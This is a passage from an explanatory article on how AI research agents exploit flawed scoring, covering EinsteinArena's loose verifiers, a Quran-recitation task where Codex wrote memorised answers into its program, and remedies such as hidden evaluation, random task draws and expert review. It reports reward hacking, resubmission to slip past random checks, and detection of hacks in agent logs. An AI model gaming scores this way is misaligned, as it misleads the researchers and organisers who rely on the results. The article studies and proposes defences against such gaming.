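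Georgiev and colleagues say that if they returned to their first problem, they would allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of a fixed width. EinsteinArena does this for its problems about functions. The verifier then only does arithmetic on a finite list of values, and an agent cannot exploit how a function behaves between sample points. For kissing numbers, Georgiev and colleagues treat a penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ as small enough for simple mathematical results to prove that an exact solution exists.

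They also warn about conditions that must hold everywhere but that a verifier checks only at selected points. EinsteinArena has two problems of this type. In one, the goal is to find a polynomial of degree 69, with every coefficient 1 or −1, whose largest absolute value on the unit circle is as small as possible. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at a million evenly spaced points. A polynomial of that degree can't change much between neighbouring points, so the score is too low by less than one part in 80 million, which matters only if two entries are almost tied.

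The other problem is riskier. It is based on the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. An agent chooses up to 2,000 whole numbers *k* and a weight *f*(*k*) for each. The sum Σ *f*(*k*)⌊*x*/*k*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, must not exceed 1 for any *x* ≥ 1, but the verifier tests only ten million random values of *x*, up to ten times the largest *k*.

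The sum changes only when *x* passes a whole number. If the largest *k* is 2,000, the verifier tests each of 20,000 cases about 500 times. If the largest *k* were ten million, there would be 100 million cases, and the verifier would miss a violation confined to one case about 90% of the time. An agent whose function failed could also resubmit it in the hope of passing on a different random sample. Anyone relying on a record for this problem should check the condition exactly, including for *x* beyond the verifier's range.

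A loose verifier does more damage on a public platform than in a private experiment. When AlphaEvolve found a loophole, the researchers could fix the code and start again. On EinsteinArena, other agents can download a false record and build on it, as contributors did with invalid ideas in Parameter Golf.

### From eleven extra spheres to the seventh decimal place

Together AI announced 11 new records in April. The organisers' later paper also lists 11 in a table, but not the same 11, and its abstract gives the total as 12. The most visible gain is in the kissing number problem, where the record rose by 11 spheres. The smallest improvements appear only in the seventh decimal place.

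Those sizes aren't directly comparable, because each problem has its own scale. One way to compare them is by how much of the gap between the known lower and upper limits each record closes. Georgiev and colleagues give an upper limit of 868 for the kissing number in dimension 11, so raising the lower limit from 593 to 604 closes 4% of the gap.

In the second autocorrelation inequality, another of the platform's problems, an agent chooses a function that is never negative and combines it with itself through an operation called convolution, which produces a new curve. The score is the average height of this curve, weighted by the curve itself, divided by its greatest height. A perfectly rectangular curve would score 1, the highest possible value. EinsteinArena's agents raised the best known score from 0.9610 to 0.9626, which also closes about 4% of the gap to 1.

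The two results differ in what people can learn from them. A page of formulas describes the 604 spheres, and mathematicians can look for the same pattern in other dimensions. The best function for the autocorrelation problem has 400,000 steps. AlphaEvolve's earlier function had 50,000 and was already so irregular that it was hard to plot. Georgiev and colleagues had predicted that more steps would raise the score, and adding steps takes more computing but not necessarily a new idea. About a quarter of EinsteinArena's gain came at the end, when one agent went from 100,000 steps to 400,000 and refined the result.

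The table gives a rough idea of what a better score adds in several of the problems for which Together AI claimed records.

| Problem | What the agent submits | What a better score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in dimension 11 | Directions of the spheres | A larger proven minimum |
| First and third autocorrelation inequalities | Step functions | A tighter limit on a constant |
| Circles in a rectangle | Positions and sizes of 21 circles | A better packing for this number of circles |
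| Tammes problem | 50 points on a sphere | A wider spacing for this number of points |
| Flat polynomials | 70 signs | A flatter polynomial of this degree |
| Prime number theorem | Up to 2,000 weights | A closer approach to a limit already known to be 1 |

The last row is the clearest case of a record that can't add to what mathematicians know about its nominal subject, the primes. Mathematicians proved the prime number theorem in 1896, so a better score shows only how close one elementary method can get to a known answer. That may interest people who study the method.

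The leaderboard also gives the same credit for a gain in the seventh decimal place whether an agent found a slightly better arrangement or only computed the coordinates of the old one more precisely. The geometry of a new arrangement may be useful, but nobody learns anything from more precise coordinates for the old one.

AlphaEvolve's results suggest that small gains of this kind are common. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the study, said an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two per problem, often in fields where it had no expertise. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had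 taken the time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

Before EinsteinArena opened, Ganzhinov had also called the lower bound on the kissing number in dimension 11 weak, and said he expected the true value to be well above 600 (HIIT, *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*). The result of 604 is a real advance, and a larger one than AlphaEvolve's, but it came on a problem where an expert already thought there was plenty of room for improvement.

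### Did sharing help?

The organisers argue that the largest gains came from agents interacting rather than from any single strong run. Their main evidence is the kissing number problem, where one agent found a promising arrangement, several reduced its overlaps, and discussion and repairs to the verifier helped them finish. The result depended on agents giving useful information to rivals they were rewarded for beating. Because solutions were public, an agent that fell behind could start from the leader's coordinates.

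This is evidence that sharing helped in the final stage. But the decisive change of geometry came from one agent and was not a refinement of the leading entry. Before that, several agents had followed the public scores to an arrangement that never produced a record. No equally well-equipped agents worked separately for comparison, so it is unclear from this case whether sharing made the search faster overall.

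The organisers' diagrams of which submission grew out of which are also uncertain. The organisers described each kissing-number submission by 140 numerical features and linked it to the most similar earlier one if the similarity passed a hand-chosen threshold. A link is better evidence that two submissions are similar than that one agent copied the other, because agents can also produce similar arrangements by using the same known method.

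The agents sometimes had human help. ClaudeExplorer, which set the final autocorrelation record, belonged to a student who gave Claude suggestions and left it to write the code. The platform's results therefore show what agents and their owners can do together, but the leaderboard doesn't record how much each contributed.

The organisers worry that a public leaderboard may push agents towards *short-horizon score-chasing*, in which they prefer quick gains to promising approaches that take longer to raise the score. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* treats this as an open empirical question. In an appendix, while explaining how they measured similarity, the organisers mention that most submissions were near-duplicates or refinements of an existing type of solution and only a few had an unusual structure, which hints that the worry may be justified.

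A lower penalty meant a real reduction in overlap, so these near-duplicates were not improving their scores by luck. Some of the refinement was also essential, because reducing the penalty from 10⁻¹³ to zero turned an almost valid arrangement into a proof. But the same kind of work on the 0.156 arrangement led nowhere, and agents could not tell from the score at the time which situation they were in.

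Many agents can also work on a problem without improving the best result. The Erdős minimum overlap problem asks how far a function can avoid overlapping with shifted copies of its complement. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 different constructions and opened 37 discussion threads on it, but none had beaten the solution from Together AI's own agents. Improvements on this problem can also be very small. In 2025 AlphaEvolve lowered the best value then known from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

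### What the verifier leaves to mathematicians

A verifier can confirm that 604 spheres fit in dimension 11, but it can't determine whether the problem was worth the computing time. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a study that used AlphaEvolve on three other problems, assigns this kind of judgement to mathematicians, who have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about, interpret the constructions, and supply the arguments that turn examples into general theorems.

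EinsteinArena's organisers chose problems that had attracted substantial research interest and whose solutions a program could check easily. The first condition makes pointless records somewhat less likely. The second restricts the kind of mathematics involved, and nearly all the problems ask for one good example, such as an arrangement or a function. The organisers acknowledge that their results don't show how well the platform would work for formal proofs, algorithm design or biology.

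To find the exact kissing number, mathematicians also have to prove that no larger arrangement exists, which requires an argument about every possible arrangement. EinsteinArena's leaderboard doesn't score this work, so an agent that lowered the upper bound of 868 would gain no points.

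## Remedies that have been proposed or tested

The organisers in the earlier cases tried several remedies. The Ladder limits what each score reveals. Anthropic's researchers tried submission caps, assigned directions and new datasets. OpenAI reran record entries and used an automated reviewer, and EinsteinArena's organisers repaired their verifiers. Researchers have since proposed or tested other remedies, each of which addresses a particular failure, but some make a different failure more likely.

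### Hiding the answers from the agents

An agent that can see the correct answers for the data it is scored on can copy them into its program. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when organisers prevent this, running the same task before and after making the score harder to exploit. The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program must identify the verses recited in an error-prone speech-recognition transcript, divide the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that are not recitation.

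The score is the sum of three error rates: for identifying verses, dividing the text, and rejecting recordings that are not recitation. Lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2. The researchers had 258 recordings from the app's users, and only four were not recitation.

Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on the task separately. Each agent had three runs. Every run started from an empty program and was limited to an hour or 30 experiments. In the open version, the score covered all 258 recordings, and the scoring program printed the correct verse numbers after a mistake.

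For the closed version, the researchers made four changes. They used 151 recordings as a feedback set and kept 107 for a final test. They stopped the scoring program from printing correct answers and gave each run its own copy of the files, with no trace of other runs. They also told both agents about the final test and warned them that memorised answers would not carry over to it.

| | Claude Code, three runs | Codex, three runs |
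|---|---|---|
| Open version: score | 0.088, 0.085, 0.062 | 0.006, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Open version: verse numbers written into the program | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
| Closed version: feedback set | 0.044, 0.098, 0.066 | 0.008, 0.045, 0.008 |
| Closed version: final test | 0.080, 0.153, 0.131 | 0.087, 0.588, 0.079 |
| Closed version: final test without rejection errors | 0.080, 0.153, 0.131 | 0.087, 0.088, 0.079 |

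In the open version, both agents arrived at much the same method, and Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude stopped after about 13 experiments. Codex continued and gained most of its final lead after that, largely by adding answers for individual recordings, which the instructions did not prohibit.

In the closed version, neither agent wrote any verse numbers into its program. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's program to do badly on new recordings, but it identified and divided verses better than Claude's. Its only poor result came from accepting one recording that it should have rejected. The final test had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the score. Codex's average gap between feedback and final scores was 4.5 times Claude's, but without that mistake the gaps were 0.065 and 0.052.

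Closing the score did not stop all drift. Two Codex runs used 20 or more experiments to bring the feedback score down to 0.008, while the third stopped after eight experiments at 0.045. If the rejection error is left out, all three did about equally well on the final test, so the extra experiments neither hurt nor clearly helped.

The study cannot show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. Its conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but an earlier passage says that disclosure alone should have less effect than all four changes together. The earlier passage is more convincing, because an agent that never sees the correct answers has little to memorise. The study also ran each agent only three times, on one task, and no agent competed with others.

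The final test left the agents without 41% of the recordings, including half of the few that were not recitation. Isolating the agents from one another also meant that the researchers had to discard and repeat some runs, including one in which an agent had read another's unfinished work through a shared version history. Contests such as Parameter Golf could not isolate contributors this strictly without stopping them from sharing good ideas.

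The best program now runs in the app. It scored 0.079 on the final test, where lower is better, while the hand-built program it replaced scored 0.760. One failed rejection accounted for 0.5 of the older program's score. Without it, the older program would have scored 0.26, still more than three times the new program's score. The new program's advantage may be slightly overstated, because the team used the final test to choose it.

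### Giving every entry the same test

Hiding the test answers does not help much if the score is too noisy to identify the better entry. Agents competing in MLE-bench's old Kaggle contests have this problem. They cannot see the official test labels, so they normally hold out part of their training data for validation and submit the program that scores best on it.

According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final entry by its test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had therefore often written a better program than the one they submitted. A better way of choosing could not capture all of this gain, because choosing by test score also favors programs that scored well by luck.

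Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise rather than the usual explanation, overfitting to the validation data. In earlier systems, agents split the data and reported their own scores, so a weak program could win because it happened to get easy validation items or because a bug inflated its score.

Testing two programs on the same items can halve the random error in comparing them. Suppose two programs are each 80% accurate and are each tested on 1,000 items. If they get different items, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about 1.8 percentage points. If they get the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.75, it is about 0.9 points, because a hard item usually lowers both scores.

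In AIRA2's remedy, *Hidden Consistent Evaluation*, the system divides the labelled data once, before the search begins. Agents train on 80%. A separate program scores every entry on another 10%, whose labels the agents never see, and those scores guide the search. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final entry.

The researchers tested the remedy by running the system with and without it on 30 competitions, about three times each. They scored each entry by percentile rank, meaning where it would have finished among the people in the original contest, with 100 as first place.

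| Search time | Agents test their own entries | Hidden Consistent Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Each average has a standard error of about four points, so the differences are too large to be luck. The gains in the paper's text are slightly smaller than those in this table, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. In both sets of figures, two more days of work clearly improved results under the new method but not under the old one. The share of runs with a medal after 72 hours rose from 47.5% to 61.1%.

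Choosing the winner on the last 10% of the data, which the search had not used, tested for overfitting. If the programs had adapted to the data that guided the search, this should have given a much better result. It made only a marginal difference, and test results kept improving during the search. Noise was therefore the main problem in these runs, and most of the benefit came from giving every entry the same external test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing time.

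Reserving 20% of the labelled data leaves the agents less to train on. Retraining the chosen program on all of the data before the official test might have partly made up for this, but the researchers did not do so. Their agents also worked as one team, so the result may not carry over to a public contest with thousands of near-duplicate submissions.

### Drawing the test at random

A final test can cover too little even if it is completely secret. Contributors who know that a fault-finding contest will test only memory faults may neglect all others, even if they never see a test program. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, studies this narrowing and proposes that evaluators keep their list of tasks private and draw from it at random.

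The model has one evaluator and one developer. The evaluator wants a system that does well on all tasks that matter, each weighted by its importance to society, but knows only some of them. The developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds a system to get the highest expected score, and then the evaluator draws the tasks. A task can be anything from a single question to a whole benchmark.

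If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some tasks, the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based on such a list can guarantee the best outcome for society. With a private list and a random draw, the developer has to prepare for every task that might appear. The resulting loss to society is at most

4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*)

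Here *μ* is the true importance of the tasks and *π* is the developer's belief about how likely each one is to appear. *B* is the largest possible difference between two systems on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the developer expects each task to appear in proportion to its importance, the loss is zero.

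Suppose three kinds of fault matter equally and a contributor has nine hours to improve a detector. After *h* hours of work on one kind, the detector finds 30√*h* per cent of the faults of that kind, so the first hours on each kind help most.

| What the contributor expects on the test | Hours on each kind | Average share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory faults only | 9, 0, 0 | 30% |
| Memory faults with a probability of 1/2, the others 1/4 each | 6, 1.5, 1.5 | 49% |
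| All three with equal probability | 3, 3, 3 | 52% |

The result depends on what the contributor expects, whatever test programs the organisers have. Organisers with test programs only for memory faults could still get the result in the last row, as long as contributors think the other kinds might appear. The guarantee can also be loose. In the middle row, the formula allows a loss of up to 60 percentage points, but the real loss is three.

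Contributors learn to predict the test as they see more tasks. If there are *N* possible tasks and the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 possible tasks and ten per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. Drawing one task per round would delay this until round 400, but it would make the ranking noisier because the standard deviation of each score would be about three times as large.

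Having many contributors could speed up this learning. If each of a hundred contributors got a separate draw of ten tasks and published them, the limit would reach 71% of its maximum after one round. Giving all contributors the same draw avoids this.

To counter leakage, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep adding neglected tasks to the test, finding them through audits or user complaints. They simulated this using results from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, which they reduced to eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of these skills. When it added no tasks, the developer's work became steadily less aligned with society's needs over 200 rounds. Adding tasks made the misalignment fall after an initial rise. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which many benchmarks do by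 default, according to the paper.

Neither the proof nor the simulation shows how real developers would respond. A developer might guess correctly that the evaluator's private list resembles public benchmarks and specialise anyway. Keeping the list up to date is also hard. HELM, a public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Keeping the list of tasks private makes scoring less transparent. On EinsteinArena, anyone can rerun a verifier and report a fault in it, but outsiders cannot check a private list. A contributor who gets a low score cannot tell whether the work was weak, the draw of tasks was unlucky or a task was defective. The organisers could publish each task after using it, which would allow later checks but also show contributors what to expect.

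### Combining several measures

An organiser can also use more than one measure. Manheim (2023) recommends this in *Building less-flawed metrics* when no single figure represents the goal well. His example is academic hiring, where publication in leading journals is a poor guide to a researcher's contribution by itself, but a better one when combined with conference invitations, funding and time spent on research.

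Averaging several measures helps if their errors differ. In the earlier selection model, quality and error had equal variance, so half of any extra score reflected higher quality. Averaging four measures with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises that share to 80%. If the measures share half of their error variance, the figure is 62%, and adding more measures of the same kind cannot raise it above 67%. Averaging scores from four language models that all prefer long answers may therefore be little better than using one model.

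Averaging several measures is less effective when contributors respond to the score, because they can look for the measure that is easiest to raise. Suppose a contest averages five measures. An hour of real work raises each measure by three points, so the average rises by three. An hour spent on a trick raises one measure by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged, so the average rises by four. Contributors who care only about rank will choose the trick, so the extra measures only change what they target. Arcadia Impact's researchers changed the weights during the essay run, and the agents soon worked out where half of the new score came from.

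A combined measure is harder to game if a high result on one part cannot make up for a low result on another. If the contest used the lowest of the five measures as its score, the trick would help only if it raised that measure. The geometric mean in Anthropic's August study is a milder version of this rule. It also helps to pair measures that a shortcut pushes in opposite directions, as that study did with its jailbreak benchmarks and its check for excessive refusal.

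These stricter rules give each measure's errors more influence. If one part of the score is based on very little data, luck on that part can decide the ranking. The Quran score had this problem even as a plain sum, because one of two recordings counted for more than the average difference between the agents. Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore advise organisers to publish the components alongside the total.

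Manheim suggests two further protections against people manipulating a known measure. Organisers can keep their choice of measures secret, or make it after the work is finished, so that contributors have less reason to concentrate on any one measure. But contributors then get less guidance about what the organisers want, and may suspect that the organisers chose the measure to favour someone. He notes that people take part less in prize contests if they fear unfair treatment.

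Adding more measures cannot settle a disagreement about the aim. Manheim gives the example of education, which people may value for academic achievement, job skills, curiosity or informed citizenship. A weighted average of all four hides the disagreement in the weights. He recommends discussing the goals first and accepting a compromise if necessary. His article is an argument with examples and does not test these strategies against one another.

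### Keeping different approaches alive

When every agent improves the same leading entry, a better approach may never be developed enough to catch up. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to two features of ordinary autoresearch. An agent's conversation fills with small changes to one idea, which makes the agent less likely to propose a new one. The agent also keeps a single version of its program and reverts any change that lowers the score, so it discards approaches that score worse at first.

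The system divides the work between a *Shepherd Agent* and many *Search Agents*. Each Search Agent works on its own branch, a separate version of the program, and cannot see the other lines of work. Some start with an empty conversation and look for a new approach. Others inherit an earlier agent's conversation and refine its program. The Shepherd Agent sees a summary of every attempt and decides where the next agents start. It is instructed not to propose specific ideas, because it could otherwise steer all the agents towards the idea it prefers.

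Virk and colleagues compared SwarmResearch with two other systems on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. In CORAL, four agents share a memory of what has worked. EvoX uses a language model to revise both programs and the way it searches for them. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.6. By the printed scores, SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten tasks, tied on two and lost on three. It beat EvoX on 12 and tied on one, although Virk and colleagues report 13 wins in the text. SwarmResearch and CORAL each had a budget of $50 per task, while EvoX used about half as much.

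Each system attempted each task only once, so small differences could be luck, such as the scores of 2.635996 for SwarmResearch and 2.635985 for CORAL on a circle-packing problem. The differences on most of the programming contests were much larger. The researchers report that SwarmResearch changed 3.2 times as many lines of code per attempt as CORAL on a typical task, which they present as evidence of broader exploration. This measure is rough, because a large change can still be based on an old idea.

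In a longer trial, agents had to speed up a language model's writing while preserving its accuracy. After about 11 hours, SwarmResearch had made the model 4.58 times as fast as the plain version on 100 held-out questions, compared with 2.26 times for CORAL and 1.80 for an ordinary autoresearch agent. The largest gain came from processing several questions together, which an agent found on a fresh branch after others had spent a long time refining different approaches. But the accuracy of SwarmResearch's version fell from 65.8% to 60.6%, mostly because more answers ran into a length limit, while the ordinary agent's version lost no accuracy.

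Keeping agents apart can also hurt their performance, as one of AIRA2's tests shows. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight separate agents that started from scratch on every attempt, without seeing any earlier programs. After 72 hours, their percentile rank was 65.2, compared with 76.0 for eight agents that built on a common collection. A single agent that built on its own earlier work reached 63.5, so running eight separate agents gained little over running one. Because the separate agents could not build on their own attempts either, their lower rank cannot be attributed to isolation alone. SwarmResearch avoids part of this problem by letting agents inherit work within a branch.

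The separation has to be actively maintained. By default, the Shepherd Agent eventually put all its agents on the leading approach, so Virk and colleagues had to write instructions against this. In Anthropic's August study, agents that received different starting ideas but shared a forum had also converged quickly. Diversity makes missed approaches less likely but does not make the score more accurate, so people still have to check what the agents claim. In the speed trial, one agent gave a convincing explanation for an apparent improvement, which proved unfounded when the researchers collected more data.

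### Asking experts to judge the research

For some research, no combination of automatic measures closely approximates the aim. Kirgis and colleagues designed their study for this kind of work, using a method they call *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the question from an unpublished paper, and the original researchers review what it writes. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the result, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. They rejected both of the agent-written papers in the study.

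The reviewers marked the papers for quality, clarity, significance and originality. One paper earned 3 out of 4 for originality, and every other mark on these criteria was 1 or 2. The reviewers objected to poorly justified data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. They rated their confidence in these verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5. Researchers can learn what to improve from such comments, but not from a position on a leaderboard.

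Ordinary peer review would be a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. This is the same kind of private selection that companies could use on Chatbot Arena.

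The shadow evaluation has serious limits. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The low marks make it unlikely that bias alone caused the rejections, but a borderline result would be hard to interpret. To check whether the result depended on the model or its software, the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That run had nearly all the same problems, including poor judgement about when the work was good enough.

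Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had a view on the outcome of their own study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI systems improving themselves. They recruited collaborators with different views and published the team's disagreements. For example, the team could not agree whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions. For future studies, they want people who expect a different result to join the core team.

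Expert judgement is slow and labour-intensive. Each review took days, and the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Organisers could not do this for the hundreds of daily submissions to Parameter Golf, but they could do it for a few finalists. It is also better for experts to judge only at the end, because contributors who could resubmit to the same expert every day would learn that person's tastes and optimise for them, as they do for the public score.

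AI reviewers might reduce the number of papers that experts have to read. During the two runs, AI reviews of the drafts raised many of the problems that the experts later found and never recommended acceptance, so they would have correctly stopped both papers. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same, so organisers would first have to check that the AI reviewers also accept good work.

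Language models are less reliable at finding dishonest steps in long logs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models 169 records of research agents at work, each containing reward hacking, and asked them to identify the commands responsible. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. The researchers had inserted the hack in 128 of the records, so the result may differ for hacks that occur naturally. An organiser could use such a model to decide which logs people should read, but a log in which the model found no hack could still contain one.

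### Human direction before and during the work

People can also help before there is any work to judge. In another part of the same study, Li and colleagues asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to design benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds in light of other models' attempts. A lower score for those models meant a harder benchmark. The researchers varied how much direction people gave the agent.

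The table shows average scores on a peer-review benchmark, in which a model decides whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The undirected agent chose its own subject. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 did not influence the revisions, so their scores show whether the benchmark was also hard for other models.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
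|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence about the subject | 84 | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 51 | 39 | 66 |

Stating the aim in general terms barely changed the benchmark's difficulty for three of the four models, but detailed direction made it much harder for all four. The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 5, which suggests that a stronger model could handle some of the added difficulty. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84.

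Advice during the work also helped. The agent made little progress in its first five rounds of building a benchmark about repairing faulty training code. The researchers then continued the run in two versions, and in one of them a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as using complete source files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 64 on the best benchmark from the version with advice and 88 on the best one from the version without it.

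Impossible tasks also produce low scores, so a low score alone did not show that a benchmark was good. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model check each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and give an overall verdict. In the peer-review run with detailed direction, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47, but failed the feasibility check. An agent guided by the score alone would have built on that version, but this agent returned to an earlier one and later reached 44 with every check passed.

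These results come from single runs, and the undirected agent worked on a different subject, which may explain part of the difference. Detailed direction also included both instructions and a selection of sources, and the study cannot separate their effects. Muse Spark 1.1 designed the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and ran the quality checks, so a flaw it fails to detect could have passed every stage.

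This remedy takes time from someone who knows the subject well enough to write detailed instructions and choose good sources. Writing one sentence of direction takes little time, but in this study it brought little of the benefit. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve. They think deciding which problems are worth making difficult will be the hardest part to hand over.
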